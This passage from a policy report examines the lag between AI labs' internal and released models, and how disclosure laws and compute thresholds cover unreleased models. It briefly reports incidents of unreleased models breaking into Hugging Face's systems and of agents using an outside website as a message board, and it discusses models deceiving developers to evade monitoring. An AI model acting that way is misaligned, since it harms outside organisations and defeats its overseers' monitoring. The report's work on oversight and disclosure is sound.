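If the labs' capability grows in a straight line, F(t) = a + rt, and the lag L is constant, then the public's capability is P(t) = a + rt − rL. The public's line has the same slope as the labs' line but is rL lower, which is 3.5 ECI points for a three-month lag at 14 points a year. A forecast of when the public will get a certain capability can ignore a constant lag, because the release dates already include it.

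A changing lag alters the slope. Differentiating P(t) gives:

observed rate = F′(t − L) × (1 − L′)

L′ is how fast the lag is growing, so it equals 0.25 if the lag grows by three months in a year. Suppose the newest public model one January is three months old, and the newest public model the next January is six months old. The lab finished the first in October and the second in July, nine months later. The public sees nine months of progress in twelve, so a true rate of 14 points a year looks like 10.5, which is 25% slower.

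The true rate of progress is the observed rate divided by (1 − L′), where L′ is the number of years the lag grows per year. If public scores rise by 14 points in a year while the lag grows by three months, the labs' own scores are rising by 18.7 points a year. If the lag shrinks by three months instead, they are rising by only 11.2. When labs disclose nothing, L′ equals 1 and the public sees no progress, however fast the labs are moving. This happens briefly between any two releases, so the formula works only on averages over several releases.

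The 25% figure applies to models disclosed a year apart. If a lab finishes two models a year apart and holds the first for three months and the second for six, the public gets them 15 months apart, and progress looks 20% slower. An analyst with a list of lags therefore has to check whether the models were finished or disclosed a year apart.

### Quantities that double

Some measures, such as METR's measure of task length, grow exponentially. *metr time horizons now 10x year* puts the doubling time of task length at four months on the 2024–25 trend and three months on 2025 alone. If a quantity doubles every d months, a constant lag of L months leaves the doubling time unchanged but divides the level the public sees by 2^(L/d). With a doubling time of four months and a lag of six, the private level is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times the public one. If the best public model manages 12-hour tasks,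 the best private one manages 34-hour tasks.

| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 months | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 5 times |

### Whether a shrinking lag could look like acceleration

If companies start releasing models sooner, progress looks faster than it is. The formula gives a quick test of whether this could explain a particular speedup.

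Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted OpenAI's log-perplexity figures by release date. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A shrinking lag could produce that speedup on its own only if it shrank by six months every month. Unless the scores are misleading, OpenAI's pretraining must really have improved faster.

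The lag does affect when the improvement began. A model released in February finished pretraining earlier. If the lag was between 2.3 and 7 months, the improvement inside OpenAI began between July and early December 2025. Epoch AI dates a 90% speedup in the best public ECI scores to April 2024, so the labs' own progress probably sped up before that.

The 1.9-fold speedup that METR found at Anthropic is also too large to be an effect of the lag. To produce it, the lag would have to shrink by almost eleven months in a year. METR also did not have to rely on release dates. The estimate of a 1.4-fold speedup for all developers is less secure. The lag would have to shrink by only 4.8 months in a year to produce it, which is about the difference between the seven-month median lag for all cases and the 2.3-month median for recent ones. But that difference built up over several years, so a shrinking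 lag probably explains only a small part of the 1.4-fold speedup.

### Whether Mythos was a jump or an acceleration

When Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, forecasters disagreed about whether its high score was a jump or an acceleration. After a jump, progress would continue at the old rate from a higher level. In an acceleration, scores would keep rising faster than the old rate.

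Anthropic fitted trend lines that change slope at different models. With the change at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the change at the next model, Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article from that spring, used a threefold increase as a rough middle value. It projected that if the faster pace lasted, the length of task a model could complete would double every month, and by the end of 2026 models would handle tasks that take a person more than five working years. The article described this as unlikely and Mythos as probably an outlier.

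Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that Anthropic had made about six months of progress in two. On Epoch's index Mythos seemed to be on trend, but that estimate came from rescaling Anthropic's own scores, so it was not independent evidence. Todd considered four explanations:

- The score was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging on the index.
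- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusual amount, which it could not keep doing.
- Models were learning general skills that would make progress on long tasks ever faster.
- AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research.

He favoured the first two. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a much larger model. He also doubted that Opus 4.6 had helped researchers enough to cause such a large improvement.

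Both analyses measured the 61 days from the release of Opus 4.6 on 5 February to the announcement of Mythos on 7 April. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* conceded that Anthropic could easily have announced Mythos much earlier or later. Todd noted that the two months would become three if a full release took another month. The public waited until 9 June for a comparable model. Measured to that date, the same gain of about 8 points took 124 days, which lowers the rate of progress from three times the old rate to 1.5 times.

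Neither date shows how fast Anthropic was progressing internally. To measure that, we have to date both models from the same event, such as the day staff got access to them. Staff had Mythos for 42 days before its announcement. The table shows the result under different assumptions about how long they had Opus 4.6 before its release.

| Staff had Opus 4.6 before its release for | Time between the two models inside Anthropic | Multiple of the old rate |
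|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 33 days | 5.6 |
| 42 days | 61 days | 3.0 |
| 90 days | 109 days | 1.7 |

The multiples are rough because the scores behind the 8 points were read from a graph and the first Mythos that staff used was an early version. Even so, the choice of date alone can change the estimated speedup from modest to very large.

Even with better dates, no one could have told in April whether progress had jumped once or accelerated. Anthropic placed Mythos's score 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year. An acceleration to 1.9 times that rate, starting in October 2025, would have added about 6.1 points by April, so either explanation would have produced nearly the same score. By October 2026, a model would be 12.2 points above the old trend if progress had accelerated, but still 5.8 points above it if progress had jumped once.

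The next public model, Opus 4.7, fell back close to the old trend, which seemed to support the jump explanation. But Opus models are smaller than Mythos, so this was a poor test of the best Anthropic could do. Once METR included unreleased models in November, a jump alone no longer fitted the scores.

A jump followed by a smaller acceleration is still consistent with the data. dprkay argued that any speedup from using Mythos internally should have taken time to appear, because researchers had to learn to use it and then train new models. If the faster trend starts ten weeks after staff got Mythos, its slope is 1.69 times the old one. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice that rate only recently. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which counts against Todd's second explanation for the steeper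 slope, though a single large increase in compute could still have contributed to the jump.

The cause is disputed. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The ordinary ECI shows one such speedup for each company. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, AI agents need not have caused Anthropic's speedup, and there is less reason to expect another one soon.

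Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives some support to the idea that reasoning models matter this much. On three of four measures, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. But several other curves fitted each measure about as well, and all three measures focused on mathematics and programming.

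A one-year forecast changes by only about 3.7 points depending on whether it assumes a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, or growth at 1.9 times the old rate with no jump. Whether growth will speed up again matters much more, and we can't tell that from a year of scores from one company.

### Dating the data points

The best date for a model is the day its training ended, if the developer has revealed it. If only some of those dates are known, a forecaster can keep the dates consistent by using release dates for every model and leaving out unreleased ones, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham did in fitting their trend. Alternatively, the forecaster can estimate each missing date by subtracting a typical lag from the release date, and carry the uncertainty in that lag into the forecast.

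Mixing release dates with the dates training ended makes progress look faster than it is. Suppose a chart shows two models released a year apart, and an analyst replaces the second with an equally good internal model, dated by the end of its training. With a lag of 2.3 months, twelve months of progress seems to have taken 9.7 months, a false speedup of 24%.

More frequent releases can have a similar effect, because a trend fitted to individual models gives more weight to periods with many releases. Epoch's main conclusions held when it checked for this by drawing a line between successive record scores and using the line's value for each day.

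### Writing a forecast that can be resolved

Forecasters should specify whether they are predicting when a model will exist or when it will be released. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025. If scores rise by 14 points a year, a released model would reach 180 in late September 2027, and with a lag of 2.3 months, a lab would have that model by mid-July. A prediction that AI will reach 180 by the end of August 2027 would then be correct only if unreleased models count.

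A forecasting question about a model's release is easy to resolve because it can specify the index, the score and the date by which the model must be publicly available. A question about whether a model exists needs a later deadline for evidence. For example, forecasters could ask whether any developer will have finished training such a model by 31 August 2027, and resolve the question using whatever has been published by 29 February 2028. Those six months would be enough for most recent cases, but not for a model that a company keeps secret for years. If no evidence has appeared by the second date, forecasters should record the result as "no public evidence" rather than "no", because a developer may have trained the model in secret.

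OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. It could meet that goal with a model that only its staff can use. A forecaster would need to decide in advance whether OpenAI's own announcement would count or whether outsiders must test the model first.

### Uncertainty about the present

A forecast of what labs have should start with an interval that is already wide today, though forecasters often start at the latest public score and widen the interval only into the future. Suppose the best public model handles 12-hour tasks. The best private model handles 15-hour tasks if the lag is 1.3 months and task length doubles every four months, but 60-hour tasks if the lag is seven months and task length doubles every three. Even assessors with inside access can be unsure about the present, as METR was about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's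 early warning threshold.

Uncertainty about today's private score matters most for short forecasts. Suppose the standard error is 2 points for that score and 4 points a year for the growth rate. If the two errors are independent, the total error after h years is √(2² + (4h)²). Three months ahead, the total is 2.2 points, but a forecaster who treated today's score as known would calculate 1 point. Two years ahead, the figures are 8.2 and 8.

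### When the correction misleads

A developer may keep improving a model before releasing it. Suppose a lab finishes training a model that scores 155, improves it for three months and releases it at 157. Someone who applies a three-month lag would assume that the lab had a 157-point model three months before the release and, at 14 points a year, has a 160.5-point model by the release. If the lab has nothing newer, its best model scores 157, and the correction overstates its best score by 3.5 points. The safest remedy is to date the score from the version that first achieved it.

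The error is in the opposite direction when a company removes abilities before release, as Anthropic did by filtering hacking requests to Fable 5. The public version can then do less than the company's model already could when training ended.

The lag may differ between abilities. Anthropic's Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's index, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects that this understates the model's lead because Anthropic built it for internal work and had less reason to give it a broad range of skills. A forecast about automated research should therefore use a measure of research ability if one is available.

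A forecaster can also correct for the lag twice by mistake. An estimate of current capability based on unreleased models already includes some or all of the progress that isn't yet public, so adding another 2.3 months of progress would overstate the lab's capability.

Correcting for the lag does not make a benchmark more realistic. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart would predict. METR's tasks have clear criteria for success and are less messy than real work. If Naam is right, multiplying a public model's task length by 2.8 gives a fair estimate of how a private model would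 score on the benchmark, but overestimates what the private model can do at work. Data on companies' internal use also need less correction for the lag, because they show how the latest models perform before the public gets them.

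## Requiring disclosure of unreleased models

Outsiders learn about unreleased models mostly when companies choose to disclose information or reveal it by mistake. A law could require companies to report some of that information routinely. Its drafters would have to decide which event triggers a report, what the report contains, who reads it and how soon it is due.

Four sets of rules show how disclosure of unreleased models can be required. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with those duties. In the United States, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*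 (2025) is in force. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which borrows much of California's wording, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, creates no legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

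### Which event triggers a report

The EU requires disclosure earliest. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the AI Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so on a plain reading the deadline can arrive before the model exists. The Commission then knows that a large model is coming, but not how good it will be. In California, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a large enough run, but starting one doesn't require it to report anything.

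None of the four sets of rules uses the end of training as a trigger. That point is hard to define, and a company could postpone it on paper by making small adjustments for months. It may also come too late, after staff have started using the model. Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use while it was still training the model, according to a system card quoted in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*.

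Internal deployment is a better trigger for disclosure, because that is when a model starts to affect the company's work, and the date can be found in the company's access records. The law would have to define how much use counts. The California Legislature refers to using a model "extensively internally" without defining "extensively." A clearer trigger would be the first day employees outside the team that trained the model can use any version of it for ordinary work. California and New York require periodic summaries about internal use, but neither requires a report when a company starts using a particular model internally.

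It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment at all. Matteo Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out arguments on both sides. A company that uses an AI system in its own operations may be "putting it into service", which the Act covers, and the system's output may be used in the EU. On the other hand, the Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product goes on the market.

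The EU code and both state laws tie disclosure to release, which is the easiest event to verify. In California and New York, the duty to disclose applies when a company makes a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving Apple or Microsoft access for security work, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would probably trigger the duty, but giving METR access to evaluate a model would not.

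A serious incident can trigger a report at any stage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, which shows that a model can harm outsiders before any duty tied to its release applies.

### A worked timeline

The Anthropic models that METR assessed in 2026 show how much can go undisclosed when developers have to disclose models only at release. The table is based on the assumptions that all the models were large enough for California's law to apply, that Model 4 finished in October, and that Anthropic filed its internal-use summary on the last day of each quarter.

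| Date in 2026 | Event | Report required by release | Quarterly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Model 2 finishes training | None | None |
| 30 September | Quarter ends | None | First chance to cover Model 2, 61 to 91 days after training |
| October | Model 4 finishes training | None | None |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment | None | Latest report is 36 days old and omits Model 4 |
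| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 | Report on Fable 5.2 | None |
| 31 December | Quarter ends | None | First chance to cover Model 4, 61 to 91 days after training |

Anthropic had held Model 2 for at least 97 days when METR reported, but a duty to disclose models upon release would not yet have applied, and it never would if Anthropic never released the model. Anthropic described Model 2 in its August risk report, but such a duty would not have required it to.

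The quarterly duty eventually covers both models, but each report is already out of date when it arrives. Suppose a company files every T months and stops gathering evidence p months before each filing. The report is p months old on arrival and T + p months old just before the next one. If writing takes two weeks, the latest quarterly report is between 0.5 and 3.5 months old whenever an official reads it. Anthropic has recently gained about 25.8 index points a year, or about 7.5 points in 3.5 months.

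Two weeks is optimistic. METR took 64 days to publish its report on four companies, which is worth 4.5 points at the same rate.

One solution is to require an extra report whenever an internal model beats the best score already reported by some margin, such as 3 points. At Anthropic's recent pace, that would mean a report about every six weeks, and reports would become less frequent if progress slowed. The quarterly deadline should remain, since a company could otherwise delay reporting by delaying the test.

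### What the report contains

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* calls for the most detail. Its Model Report includes all evaluation results relevant to the model's serious risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The report also describes the company's safeguards and the access outside evaluators had.

The Model Report must also describe in general terms how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ from its current ones. The company's safety framework, a separate document, must estimate when the company will have a model in a higher risk category than any it has now. Both are useful early warnings, but a company that already had a more advanced model could meet the Model Report requirement with a few vague sentences.

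California requires much less disclosure about internal models. The quarterly summary covers "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company that thinks such an incident very unlikely can say so without describing what its best model can do. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told Transformer that the state laws set no minimum standard for the safety practices companies describe.

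To track the disclosure lag and the capability gap, a regulator would need only a few facts about each internal model:

- when training ended and when staff first got access
- its scores on a fixed set of tests, alongside those of the company's best released model
- what staff use it for, including whether it helps to train its successors
- whether the company plans to release it, and when

None of these reveals how the company made the model. None of the four sets of rules clearly requires all of them.

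### Who reads it

Amendments can turn a bill's public reports into confidential ones, as happened in California. An early version of the state's bill would have required companies to publish their internal-use assessments. Transformer reports that companies fought the requirement, and a California State Assembly analysis lists its removal among the amendments. Companies now send summaries of the assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

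A confidential report is useful only if the official who receives it can understand it and respond. California has one AI science adviser to review the summaries, according to Transformer, and the state can't order a company to change how it uses a model internally. New York may do better because its reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can issue regulations, and the large developers will fund the office.

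The EU's AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and the company may remove commercially sensitive information from it.

The White House Accord requires the least disclosure outside the company. Each signatory monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The monitoring covers unreleased models and starts earlier than most of the legal reporting duties, but the Accord doesn't require companies to share the results with the government or the public. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according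 to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies' results might not be comparable even if they were published.

Embedding outside evaluators in a company is a compromise between public and confidential reporting. The evaluators work there for weeks, question staff and read records, then publish their conclusions without most of the underlying data, as METR did at Anthropic. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets evaluators send details of their access directly to the AI Office and requires companies to let them keep control over publishing their findings.

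METR could do its work only because Anthropic agreed to it. A law could give evaluators a right of access and stop companies from vetoing their conclusions. Illinois has done part of this by requiring outside audits from January 2028. According to Transformer, the auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is good.

### How soon it is due

The next table compares the deadlines for everything except incidents.

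| Rule | Trigger | Report and reader | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model passes the compute threshold, or will pass it | Notification to the Commission | Two weeks |
| EU code | Release in the EU | Model Report to the AI Office | Day of release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| EU code | Regular interval | Updated report on the company's most capable released models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
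| California, and New York from 2027 | Release | Public report on the model | Day of release |
| California | Regular interval | Confidential summary on internal use to the state | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| New York, from 2027 | Regular interval | Confidential summary on internal use to the state | Every three months, or another schedule that the state accepts |
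| White House Accord | Not specified | Internal team's and auditor's reports to a board committee | Not specified |

New York's quarterly duty is slightly stronger than California's. In California, a company can choose a longer interval by informing the state in writing, as long as the interval is reasonable, while in New York the regulator has to agree to the longer interval.

Under the Accord, companies have until 31 December 2026 to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will introduce its controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for the controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. An outsider may be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not what the auditor finds.

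### Reporting incidents

Incident reports have the shortest deadlines.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days |
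| New York, from 2027 | "Critical safety incident" | 72 hours |
| California, and New York from 2027 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| White House Accord | No reporting duty | – |

The definitions of a critical safety incident matter more than the reporting deadlines. In both states, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The California State Assembly analysis shows that lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

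As a result, the Hugging Face break-in seemingly would not have been reportable under any of the state laws, a view Transformer attributes to Mackenzie Arnold. New York's 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that qualify for reporting.

The EU's position is less clear. A spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the Commission of its cyber incident (Swissinfo, *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that other experts think the Act doesn't apply to tests before a model reaches the market. A Commission official disagreed, arguing that it can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the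 EU market.

According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems, and the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require one. The EU could remove much of this doubt by stating that unauthorised access to another organisation's systems must always be reported, whether or not the model is on the market.

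All the deadlines in the table start when the developer discovers the incident or learns that its model was involved. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German website for software developers as a message board. Four outside researchers documented the activity and counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. Infobae reports that the Commission received an incident report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when. Outsiders can measure the delay only if a report gives the dates when the incident began, when the company discovered it and when the company reported it.

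The public may learn of an incident much later than the regulator does. California's emergency office must summarise the incidents it has reviewed in a yearly report to the legislature, without naming the companies. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so an incident from January 2026 could be almost a year old when the report appears. New York's first summary is due a year later.

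The penalties for not reporting are small. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California's maximum is $1 million. OpenAI spent about $1 million on research and development every half hour in 2025.

### Objections to earlier disclosure

Anthropic redacted METR's report on the grounds that details could help rivals. That is a good argument against publishing methods, and it even applies to some confidential reports. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* asks companies to tell the AI Office about things like new model designs that greatly improve efficiency, and a leak of that information could save a rival months of experiments.

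The argument against disclosure is weaker for dates and test scores, though news of a result can still spur imitators, as it did with GPT-3. Reporting scores confidentially to a regulator avoids most of this problem. The regulator could publish them a few months later, when rivals would learn less from them.

Requiring companies to explain their redactions also helps. In California and New York, a company that removes something from a required public document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the company was honest about its reason. The EU's code lets companies remove information from their public summaries without marking the cuts.

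**Security.** A government office that holds reports on every company's best models would be an obvious target for spies. Delaney and Acharya call internal models "the crown jewels that adversaries desperately want to steal", yet they still want more transparency about them (AI Frontiers). Transparency and security are compatible if the reports leave out anything a thief could use directly, such as weights, training code or unrepaired security flaws. Evaluators can read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, so no copy leaves. California and New York also require their offices to limit which staff can see the reports.

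METR's assessment of Anthropic, the most thorough so far, took METR a little over half a person-year. Anthropic's staff also had to answer questions and find data, but this is a small burden for a company of its size. It would be heavier for a startup, so California and New York require the internal-use summaries only from developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Both states also accept a system card as the release report if it contains the required information.

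Duplication is a more reasonable complaint. From January 2027, a company that follows the EU code may have to report one incident to New York within 72 hours, to the EU within five days and to California within 15 days, and each place uses different definitions. California and New York can instead accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule. Congress hasn't passed such a law, but it is considering a bill called the FRONTIER Act, according to Crowell & Moring.

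California asks companies to summarize any assessment they have made, which gives them an incentive to assess less so that they have less to report. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring a minimum set of tests for every internal model above a certain size.

The replies to these objections rely heavily on confidential reporting, but outsiders can't tell if a confidential report is false or empty. California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, but lawmakers removed contractors from that protection, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Regular visits by embedded evaluators would be a stronger check, because they wouldn't depend on an employee taking a personal risk.

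### How to judge a disclosure

A reader can use these signs to judge whether a company has told the public enough about its unreleased models:

- It gives the date on which the evidence stops as well as the date of publication. Otherwise nobody can tell how old the findings are.
- It covers the best model the company has, including any it doesn't plan to release, or states that no internal model is better than the best released one. A report limited to "deployed" models leaves this open.
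- It gives figures on a scale that the company has used before, with a margin of error. Wording such as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" is too vague.
- It names the outside assessors and explains what they could see, who paid them and whether the company could change their text.
- It marks each redaction and gives the reason. Ideally, an assessor who has read the full version also states whether the missing material would change the conclusions.
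- It includes some results that the company would rather not publish.

METR's report on Anthropic does well on most of these. When reports are confidential, the public can only judge the regulator. The regulator could publish how many reports it received, from which companies and on what dates, and how often it asked for more information, without revealing anything about the models.

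## Deciding which developers a rule or agreement must cover

A disclosure rule or an agreement to slow development has to define which developers it covers. A definition that is too broad burdens companies that pose little risk, while one that is too narrow leaves out developers that can then build what the others have agreed to hold back.

### How compute thresholds select developers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. Most regulators use training compute as a stand-in for how dangerous a model is, which nobody can measure before the model exists. Erben and colleagues note that a developer can estimate compute before training, that outsiders can verify it, and that it tracks cost, so the rule applies to the companies with the most resources.

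The EU AI Act's *Article 51* imposes stricter duties on general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

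California's law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations used to train a model. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack, a legal reference site. The heavier duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

The 10^26 figure comes from two federal measures that the Trump administration withdrew in 2025. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report models above that figure, and his administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 used it to define "controlled models".

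A threshold this high may already miss some of the best models. Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. On a plain reading, those aren't frontier models under California law, so Anthropic could release them without the public report the law otherwise requires. It publishes system cards anyway, but a less open company with equally good methods would not have to.

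### Two ways a fixed threshold fails

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because developers keep training larger ones. Kumar and Manning estimate that the compute used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade, and forecast that over 100 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and letting developers rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to review the threshold in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory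 threshold a looming test* that, as of April, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

A fixed compute threshold also stops covering capabilities it once covered. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, which is well below California's threshold and just above the EU's. The table shows how quickly this happens at the three rates of improvement used earlier to estimate chip requirements.

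| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed in one year | Needed in two years | Falls below 10^25 FLOP after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20 times | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

Fixing one of these problems makes the other worse. To keep covering only models trained with nearly as much compute as the largest run, a regulator would have to raise a 10^26 threshold about 4.5-fold a year, to 4.5 × 10^26 after one year. To keep covering the same capability, it would have to lower the threshold to 1.7 × 10^25 over the same year. The two thresholds would be 27-fold apart after one year and about 730-fold apart after two, so a regulator has to decide whether the rule is meant to target the leading developers or a particular danger. Erben and colleagues recommend targeting the leading developers,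 and would use compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

A developer can also get more out of a small model by using more compute when it runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU's threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code don't account for this. In its hypothetical example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 by making many attempts at each problem or reasoning for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this extra compute could make training-compute thresholds unworkable, but also notes that many current techniques reach a plateau, so someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual compute might be unable to make good use of most of it.

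### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

One option is a threshold that officials can update. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would only let officials raise theirs and would require a review at least every two years. Officials would have to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, but those are mostly a reason to lower the threshold. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls 36-fold in two years.

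Under the bill's text, a regulator could move the thresholds, but only in ways that exempt developers from the bill's duties. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes a critic who called the bill awful, arguing that the regulator could use that power to hurt open-weight developers.

A rule could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of new models meeting this threshold would stay at around 15 a year, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. The regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. Developers would also have trouble predicting whether a planned model would be covered, since that would depend on how much compute their rivals used.

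Leading developers that train efficiently could fall outside the rule altogether. The largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would be a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25. Anthropic says many of its 2026 models used far less than 10^26 FLOP, so the rule might cover Grok 4 but not better Claude models.

A rule could cover developers whose models cross a **capability threshold**, which a regulator could test directly, for example by checking whether a model can break into a network unaided. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Capability tests catch efficient models that compute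 rules miss, but they can be run only once a model exists, and the regulator has to replace tests that have become too easy.

A rule can set its threshold by company. The FRONTIER Act has two upper tiers for developers, based on their finances over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, and it must also retain a licensed outside body to assess its safety work continuously. OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 alone would meet the $10 billion test. Spending is fairly hard to hide, but the law has to define it carefully. A draft statute by Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, counts spending on staff, data and contractors used for frontier research and excludes general overhead.

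The bill has two gaps. A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending test to be in an upper tier, so a lab that spent $10 billion and sold nothing would be in neither, even though such a lab might be keeping its best model to itself. The upper tiers also apply only to companies that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, so a company whose methods were good enough to need less compute could stay out of those tiers however much it spent.

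The next table applies each test to three invented developers. Company A has large revenues and trains a leading model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Company B is small and matches that model a year later with a sixth of the compute. Lab C spends $10 billion, sells nothing and trains a leading model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Test | Company A | Company B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Covered | Only if the Commission designates it | Covered if it releases the model |
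| Over 10^26 FLOP | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Over 10^26 FLOP and high revenue | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A tenth of the largest known run | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| A fixed capability | Covered | Covered | Covered, if someone tests the model |
| Over $1 billion of AI spending | Covered | Missed | Covered |

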